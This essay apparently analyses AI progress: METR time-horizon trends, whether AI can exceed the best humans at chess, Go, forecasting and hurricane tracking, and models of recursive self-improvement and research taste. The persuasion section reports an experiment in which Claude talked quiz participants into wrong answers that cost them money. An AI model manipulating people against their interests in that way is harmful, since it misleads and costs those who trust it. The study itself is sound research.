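In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Twenty months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table's rates for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

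| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Trend reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The pace has therefore almost doubled on a logarithmic scale, much as it did on Epoch AI's index. Both measures rely heavily on programming, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, so the exact rate also depends on which models and tasks are included in the trend.

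None of these horizons marks human level. A 27-hour task is one that skilled people finished in about 27 hours, and many of them could finish a longer one if paid to continue. The eight-hour working day and the 40-hour working week are employment customs. Researchers could define a human horizon as the task length at which half of people fail, but the result would depend on whom they recruited and when they let people give up.

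Comparing models and people on the same tasks avoids this problem. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models must have passed those people at some point, yet horizons were still growing quickly afterwards. This counts against a lasting stall at that level, at least in programming.

### Uneven hours and changing tasks

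The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for them. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

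This matters for the apparent acceleration because models went through the easier doublings first. GPT-4 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 about 45 minutes in December 2024, according to a formula Epoch AI fitted to convert its capability scores into horizons. The later doublings came faster even though they required more improvement, so if Fithian's curve is right, doubling times understate how much progress sped up after 2024.

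Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, changing how the human times were calculated moved individual horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it recorded shorter times for those tasks than the people who did the easy ones would have needed, and the true growth was faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the published data.

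METR has also had to change its tasks to keep up with the models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*, and models had already solved most of the expanded set that replaced them. When a model fails only a few tasks, each one has a large effect on its horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

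The November update added longer and harder tasks, which made the 27-hour figure possible. But if the new tasks happen to suit AI better than old ones of the same length, measured horizons will jump even if models haven't improved. METR's estimates of the recent pace of progress had already risen considerably with the expanded set in early 2026. The safest comparison of pace would run old and new models on the same tasks, with enough tasks of every length to challenge each model.

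### Work that a program can't mark

The steep trends come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own staff judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The bar is a human standard, so this is close to the measurement we want, but two grades a year apart can't show whether the pace of progress changed between them.

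Figures from inside AI companies also suggest slower progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length extrapolated from METR's chart. For the same models, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

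Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would have the same effect as a wrong answer key. If more than a fifth of employees' requests can't be completed as worded, no model can succeed at 80% of them. The slower growth is still a reason not to assume that the acceleration in programming extends to every kind of work.

### What would point to human level?

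Each possible cause of a bend should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Human level itself | Bends at the same point relative to people, in different years for different skills |
| A new training method | Bends at about the same date in the skills it suits, whatever level models had reached |
| Faster growth in spending | A bend against time that disappears when ability is plotted against compute |
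| AI help with research | A bend that starts at the companies whose AI helps most, including in skills far from human level |
| A limit of the test | A bend that disappears on a harder test |

A new training method best explains the acceleration since 2024. Progress on several measures sped up around when reasoning models arrived, models without that training seem to have kept to the old pace, and progress didn't speed up on a test that the training probably didn't suit. This doesn't rule out human level as the cause, because the measures that sped up all rely on mathematics and programming, and models may have reached similar human levels in both at around the same time. A better test would be a skill in which models were still far below people in 2024, such as solving abstract visual puzzles. If progress in that skill sped up in 2024, the training method is the likelier cause, but if it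 speeds up only when models match experts, human level becomes a serious candidate.

AI help with research can't explain much of the first acceleration, since the best models of April 2024 could only manage software tasks of about five minutes. It may explain a later acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with most of the key evidence redacted.

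The effects of spending are harder to separate from those of the training method, because companies rapidly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning once they saw that it worked. They could do this cheaply while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute, but progress may slow once it takes up most of the budget. If that happens while models are near expert level in many fields, the slowdown will look like a barrier at human level, even though the cost of compute will have caused it.

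## How much room is there above the best humans?

A rising cost of compute can slow progress on a task that still has plenty of room for improvement. Progress could also slow because the best people already do the task nearly as well as anything could. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is usually so. They expect AI to "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world tasks, as it did in chess. In many others, they think chance causes a large "irreducible error" that no forecaster or planner can remove, and that people already perform close to the limit it sets.

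Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Limits of the task and limits of the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a line from mouse to Einstein and beyond means much, because nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank different species on one scale. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster progress, compares the objection about scale to arguing that no machine can be larger than a person. Size has no single measure either, since a snake can be 40 feet long and six inches wide,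 but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The comparison works for extreme differences, but it doesn't help determine how much room there is above the best humans on a particular task. The argument about irreducible error doesn't need a single scale.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* sort the limits on human ability into three kinds, with an example of each:

- computational limits, as in chess
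- intrinsic limits, as in writing
- limits of knowledge, as in medical research

A limit is intrinsic only if it comes from the task itself, in which case it applies to every person and program. A limit set by the machine changes when engineers change the machine. For example, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,000 points when it played the same game, Go, without search.

When a lack of knowledge limits performance, collecting more data can raise the limit. Nobody can tell from existing records whether an untried drug works, so someone has to test it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to restrict how fast AI can experiment on people. AI Futures Project replies that some learners need far less data than others. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades. Better learners could therefore learn more from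 the same drug trials, though they would still have to wait for the results.

The reply also gives a reason to doubt that the limit is at the level of the best human. The best person in a village of 100 is usually worse than the best in a city of a million, who is worse than the best in the world. If ability follows a bell curve, they are about 2.3, 4.75 and 6.3 standard deviations above average. The task is the same in each case, so the best human's level depends partly on how many people have tried it.

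### Chess and Go

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford puts the Elo ratings of the best chess engines above 3600, compared with Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. At 718 points behind, Carlsen would have an expected score of 1.6% under the Elo formula, or about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. The deficit is a third of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen, although very few games between humans and engines connect the two sets of ratings.

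Draws limit how much further the lead can grow. Suppose that a champion can hold even a perfect opponent to a draw in a share f of their games, and loses the rest. The champion's expected score is f/2, so the perfect player's lead in rating points is:

d = 400 × log₁₀((1 − f/2) / (f/2))

If the champion draws one game in 100 against a perfect player, the perfect player would lead by 920 rating points, or by 1,320 if the champion draws one in 1,000. Nobody knows the true draw rate, but as long as it is above zero, engine ratings measured against people must eventually level off.

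Handicaps are another way to measure the gap. Scott Alexander notes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that when engines first beat champions, a one-pawn head start was enough to put the human ahead again. Engines can now give away about 2.4 pawns, and the third pawn is taking them slightly longer than the first two. Anthropic's Claude Fable estimated that perfect play would level off at three to five pawns above grandmasters, though Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning. If that is right, engines have covered between half and four-fifths of the distance from grandmasters to perfect play.

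Machines have a far larger lead over people at multiplication than at chess. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?) attributes the difference to chess strategy, which involves complex patterns that human brains are fairly good at recognising. Computers still win at chess because it also rewards exploring thousands of possible continuations, which people do badly.

In Go, AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against top professionals suggests a lead of more than 500 Elo points. A 500-point lead gives about a 95% chance of winning each game, and a program with that chance would win 60 games in a row less than one time in 20. If AlphaGo Zero's 363-point lead over Master can be added to Master's lead over professionals, a top professional would win fewer than one game in 100 against AlphaGo Zero.

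A program can have a large lead over professionals and still not be close to perfect. Researchers trained an opponent to look for positions that a superhuman Go program misjudged. The opponent won regularly with unusual play, even though ordinary amateurs could beat that opponent. A perfect player would have no such weakness, so Go programs may still have room to improve when their ratings level off.

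### Can anyone forecast politics better?

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecaster. If the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster could remove only the 0.01. This is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

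But the best possible forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and the other half a 50% chance, and nobody can tell which are which. The best forecast is then 70% for every event, which gives an average score of 0.21. Someone who learns to tell the two kinds apart scores 0.17. Part of the error that seemed irreducible came from ignorance, and nobody could have learned this from the human forecasters' own results.

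Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a direct contest between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and estimate probabilities. In early 2026, ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. For an event that happens, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie. The last column of the table shows each average score as the typical difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened.

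| Period | Bots' average score | Bots' probability compared with professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |

The gap in 2026 was small enough to be due to chance. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. In a separate tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans came first and second and a bot came third. A bot won a tournament on finance.

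AI has also caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the benchmark ForecastBench. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* reported that a specialised system had equalled them. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

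But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with a human record that has stayed the same. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for adjusting for this time gap becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another problem is that ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer them. People in these markets bet on events, and the price reflects how likely they think each event is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' median and the best AI system came closest, but either would have been hard to tell apart from a program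 that just copied the price.

The best evidence of room above human forecasters comes from combining forecasts. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. Adding another forecast could not have improved the price if the market had already been at the limit of predictability.

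### How much better could forecasts get?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects little further improvement. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, for instance by capping salaries so that rich clubs can't hire all the best players. The markets beat always guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while the professionals beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics.

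Alexander estimated the ceiling on forecasting ability using a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect score is 100. His estimates depend on how much AI adds to the best human forecasting. To illustrate each ceiling, he imagined events that a prediction market puts at 50% and calculated the average probability that the AI would give to the ones that happen.

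| If AI adds as much as | Ceiling | Average probability for events that happen | Forecasts that produce this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets added to simple statistical models | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| The best forecasting team added to ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| Chess engines added to human champions | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% |

The last column shows why 54% is a bigger improvement than it sounds. Suppose the AI replaces each forecast of 50% with either 64% or 36%, and these probabilities are accurate. Among the events that happen, its forecast will have been 64% in 64% of cases and 36% in the rest, so its average forecast for those events is 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 54%. People would make many decisions differently at 64% than at 36%.

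The ceilings are rough guesses based on analogies, and Alexander relied on AI for some of the arithmetic, but they suggest how long a test will take. In mid-2026 the best AI forecasters scored about 30, and bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that pace they would pass the professionals in early 2027 and reach 56 in early 2029. If they stopped improving at 35 to 40, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. As of August 2026 the prediction had not been refuted, since bots had roughly matched trained forecasters without clearly outperforming them.

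### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically have an AI talk people into serious sacrifices. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with small ones. Participants earned money for correct answers in an online quiz, while either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. Claude succeeded more often in both cases, even though the human persuaders were paid for succeeding. The people it talked into wrong answers earned less.

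This is evidence against a ceiling at the level of ordinary people. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people, and the human persuaders in the quiz weren't professional negotiators or salespeople. Giving up a little quiz money is also very different from giving up a job or a house. AI Futures Project argues that someone who had met only the people of one village couldn't have imagined the charisma of Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. That is a reason not to assume that the most persuasive person so far is at the limit, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit is.

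### The paths of hurricanes

Weather prediction has a true limit because small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time, making forecasts less accurate the further ahead they go. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. For example, if errors double every two days, each extra two days of useful forecast requires halving the initial error, and repeated halving soon becomes impractical.

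Even so, expert forecasters had not reached that limit. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared the DeepMind model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths were smaller, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and it predicted their strength about as well. If errors double every two days, a 30% smaller error gives about one extra day of warning.

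The experts who make the official forecasts already use computer models, including DeepMind's. That model therefore outperformed trained people who had much better tools than Narayanan and Kapoor's "simple automated tools". Predicting storm tracks is different from predicting elections, but the result shows that people can be well short of the limit of predictability even in a chaotic system.

### Where experts fall short

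Sotala's analysis of human expertise helps to explain which tasks leave room above the best people. Experts build up mental patterns that let them recognise a situation and know what to do. They can also simulate in their heads what might happen next. Both take practice with feedback. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members generally perform well or badly:

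| Experts who perform well | Experts who perform badly |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Clinical psychologists |
| Chess masters | Court judges |
| Mathematicians | Personnel selectors |
| Accountants | Intelligence analysts |
| Test pilots | Stock brokers |

Weather forecasters do the same task repeatedly, using the same criteria, and soon find out whether they were right, whereas personnel selectors never see how the applicants they rejected would have done.

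AI can surpass the best humans even in the professions on the left, where experts have had the feedback they need to become good and we might expect AI to gain least. Machines have clearly beaten the best people at chess, and in 2026 they proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Feedback brings experts close to the limit of what a human brain can do, but that may be far below the best possible performance. For example, a chess master can't calculate millions of positions, even with excellent feedback.

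The experts on the right could be performing badly for two reasons, and their poor performance alone doesn't show which is correct. One is that feedback is missing or slow. In that case, there may be a lot of room above them, and a program that learned from thousands of practitioners' records could find patterns that none of them had seen. But the program would also need to know the outcomes, so missing or slow feedback could limit it too. The other reason is that outcomes are mostly chance, as short-term share prices may be, so more feedback won't help anyone much.

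More processing power may help little with some tasks. Windows on Theory, a blog on theoretical computer science, argues that AI's advantage should be much greater in chess than in teaching kindergarten. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, because people may not be near those limits.

### Ceilings at different heights

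If the room above the best humans varies this much between tasks, AI progress will slow at different points relative to people. Suppose AI improves by one SD a year on three tasks, whose ceilings are 0.5, 2 and 10 SDs above the best human. It would stop improving on them six months, two years and ten years after passing the best human. On the first task, this would look like a barrier at human level. Progress averaged across many such tasks would slow gradually over years.

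Limits on how well tasks can be done would make human level a single special point only if many unrelated tasks had ceilings just above the level of the best humans. Chess, Go and hurricane track forecasting don't fit that pattern. Political forecasting still might, and the results on persuasion are too limited to tell whether it does.

Competition can also make the limits of performance seem to lie near human level when they don't. Traders bet on whatever they can predict until the price reflects it, so they can't predict the remaining price movements, though a machine might. Better forecasting programs would then make money for a while, as some reportedly did on prediction markets in 2026. Once enough traders used such programs, prices would reflect the programs' forecasts too, and beating the market would again look almost impossible, even though forecasting had improved.

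## Does progress change once AI can do AI research?

Reaching human level at AI research could change the pace of AI progress, even if reaching it at chess or law does not. A training run has no special threshold at the level of the best human, but people invent the algorithms, choose the data and design the experiments behind each new model. An AI that matched them at this work would increase the supply of researchers. A company can't hire a hundred thousand leading scientists in a month, but it could run as many copies of the AI as its computers allow.

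*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could slow down even after AI takes over all the research, if new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

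### The feedback loop

A simple version of their model has two quantities. A is algorithmic efficiency, so when A doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and computers for experiments.

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

Here c is a constant, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort doubles too. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research inputs and efficiency have both tripled each year. Growth can stay steady only if R and A^β grow equally fast, so these estimates imply that β is about 1.

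When AI does the research, R depends on A. Suppose that each doubling of A brings k doublings of R. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(k − β), and progress accelerates without any extra staff or computers if:

k > β

The table works through a case on each side of this condition, with β at 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if k = 0.6 | Months needed if k = 1.3 |
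|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Third | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Fifth | 18.2 | 2.6 |

AI does the research in both columns, but five doublings take 56 months in the first and 21 in the second. If the pattern in the second column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within 32 months, so the formula must fail at some point, when algorithms approach a physical limit or run short of data.

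Even in the first column, the arrival of an AI workforce could greatly speed up progress for a while. If research effort suddenly rose tenfold, the growth rate would also rise tenfold, then fall back to its old value by the time A had grown 316-fold, when A^0.4 reaches 10. This would take about 20 months. At the old rate of one doubling every six months, A would have grown only tenfold in that time. The progress curve would therefore bend upward when AI reached human level at research, and growth would later return to its old rate.

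Cunningham and colleagues also estimated which side of the condition AI is on. A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. With β at 1, progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI had added nothing at the start of that period, the gain per point is:

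ln(4) / 16 ≈ 9%

This corresponds to a k of just under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make k even lower. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the whole period could therefore miss a recent crossing of the threshold.

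An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could keep getting better at tuning training algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without improving as quickly at management or medicine. Progress would then speed up on some measures of AI capability but not on others.

### A point or a slope?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for gradual acceleration in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it, and companies will find that one worth using. AI progress would then start to speed up well before AI matched the best researcher, and would speed up further as AI took over more of the work.

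A standard formula from computing shows how much partial automation can achieve. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

| Share of the work that AI does, 100 times as fast | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Christiano's argument fits the upper rows, where research is already nine times as fast while people still do a tenth of the work. The lower rows support those who expect a sharper change, because automating that last tenth speeds research up by another factor of eleven. If AI took over the last few tasks within months, progress would seem to jump.

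The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes a fixed mix of work, when engineers who no longer write code can spend the time on other parts of the project. But it also leaves out any loss in quality when AI takes over a task.

AI could take over the last human research task at a point that looks nothing like general human level. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system might code far better than anyone alive for years before it could choose research questions as well as a good scientist. The rate of progress would change when AI's weakest necessary research skill became good enough.

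So far, the evidence favours a gradual speed-up over a sudden one. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, yet AI already seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace there had doubled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, Anthropic would have been moving at only 1.2 times its old pace without it.

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate came from eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, including about fifteen interviews. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models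 are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

The amount of code written is a less certain measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, so the average line may well be worth less.

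Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds if and only if k exceeds β. A company that now progresses twice as fast may go on to progress four times as fast, or it may have had a one-off gain that will fade as ideas get harder to find.

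### When computers are the bottleneck

AI systems that do research would still need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even an unlimited supply of researchers who work instantly can only double its speed.

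Unlike human researchers, AI researchers also run on the same chips that their experiments need, so running more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

How much a shortage of compute slows AI research depends on whether clever researchers can make up for it. They might run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or predict the results of some without running them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this from past spending was inconclusive.

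Compute could also limit what a new algorithm is worth. Many algorithmic gains have appeared only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, where T is training compute and C is capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing. Automated researchers would then soon run out of improvements that their company's computers could use. More capable AI would bring in revenue to buy more chips, but building data centres takes much longer than copying a program.

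This bottleneck would make reaching human-level ability at research less important. Progress would speed up for a while when AI took over the work, and then its pace would depend mainly on the supply of chips.

### Choosing better experiments

A researcher with good judgement about which experiments to run learns more from the same amount of compute. People in the field call this judgement research taste, and it matters most when compute is scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it by comparing 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks.

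They kept the tasks secret but published one they had discarded. In that task, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion tokens in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selected text to predict good text as well as possible.

To separate judgement from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, do the programming for everyone. A model or human expert described an experiment, the coder ran it and reported the results, and the researcher decided what to try next. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single graphics processor. At least two experts tried each task, and the better attempt became the human baseline. The measure of taste is:

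compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed, for the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Models were still well below the level of the best expert when the rate changed. Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before the change, had a multiplier of only 0.14 on the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn report one. The faster trend then continued past 1 with no visible change in rate, although only a few models have passed that point.

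Progress did not accelerate on another measure, the models' final scores relative to the expert's, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Diminishing returns can reconcile the two trends. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours but takes until hour 40 to reach 1.0. A model that scores 5% higher at every stage reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2. Small improvements in quality can therefore save a lot of compute. Whether the quality or the compute savings matter more depends on whether compute is the bottleneck.

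Real research is messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at recognising noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

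Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not require invention.

TasteVal also sets the problem in advance, but a research leader has to choose it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

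Whether AI matches human researchers also depends on the budget. In July 2026 METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors' accounts suggested that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement. The best agents were better value than people on budgets up to about $3,000, but worse value beyond that, because they found the easier improvements cheaply and then ran out of ideas. An AI can therefore be above human level on a one-week project and below it on a one-year project in the same field, which makes it hard to name a date when AI matches human researchers.

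### Using the human range as a ruler

AI Futures (2025) built its forecasting model around research taste. The model's first milestone is an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The next is an AI with the taste of the best human researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. After that, AI Futures measures progress in units of the human range. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.

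The model converts these distances into research output. If z is the number of SDs by which a researcher exceeds the median, then approximately:

research taste = 3.7^(z/3)

In the model, a researcher 3 standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher does. If that is the company's best researcher, a superintelligent one is 9 standard deviations above the median and gets 51 times as much. The model also caps research taste, so growth slows before it becomes implausibly fast.

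The figure of 51 comes from far outside the range of anyone in the company. A straight line through the same two human points gives a very different answer:

| SDs above the median | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 51 | 9.1 |

The two curves stay close between the median and the best researcher, but differ more than fivefold at 9 SDs. The answers of 12 people surveyed for the model fit the exponential within the human range, but no survey of human researchers can show which curve holds beyond that range.

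The model can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of capability comes faster than the last through better taste alone. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, the same condition as k > β. When the model came out in December 2025, co-author Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years.

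TasteVal's results make a singularity more likely in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, chose parameters in August 2026 under which taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using their figure instead raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

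A doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index, so at the measured rate, taste doubles with almost every doubling of effective compute. In the simple model with β at 1, taste alone is then almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error in either number changes the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent pace will continue and that the skills they didn't test are improving just as fast.

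They also put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' model, where the loop sustained itself across most of the plausible range if AI did all the research. With a third of the research budget still going to people, the loop sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This supports the view that progress would change more sharply once the last human bottleneck is removed.

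### Six orders of magnitude

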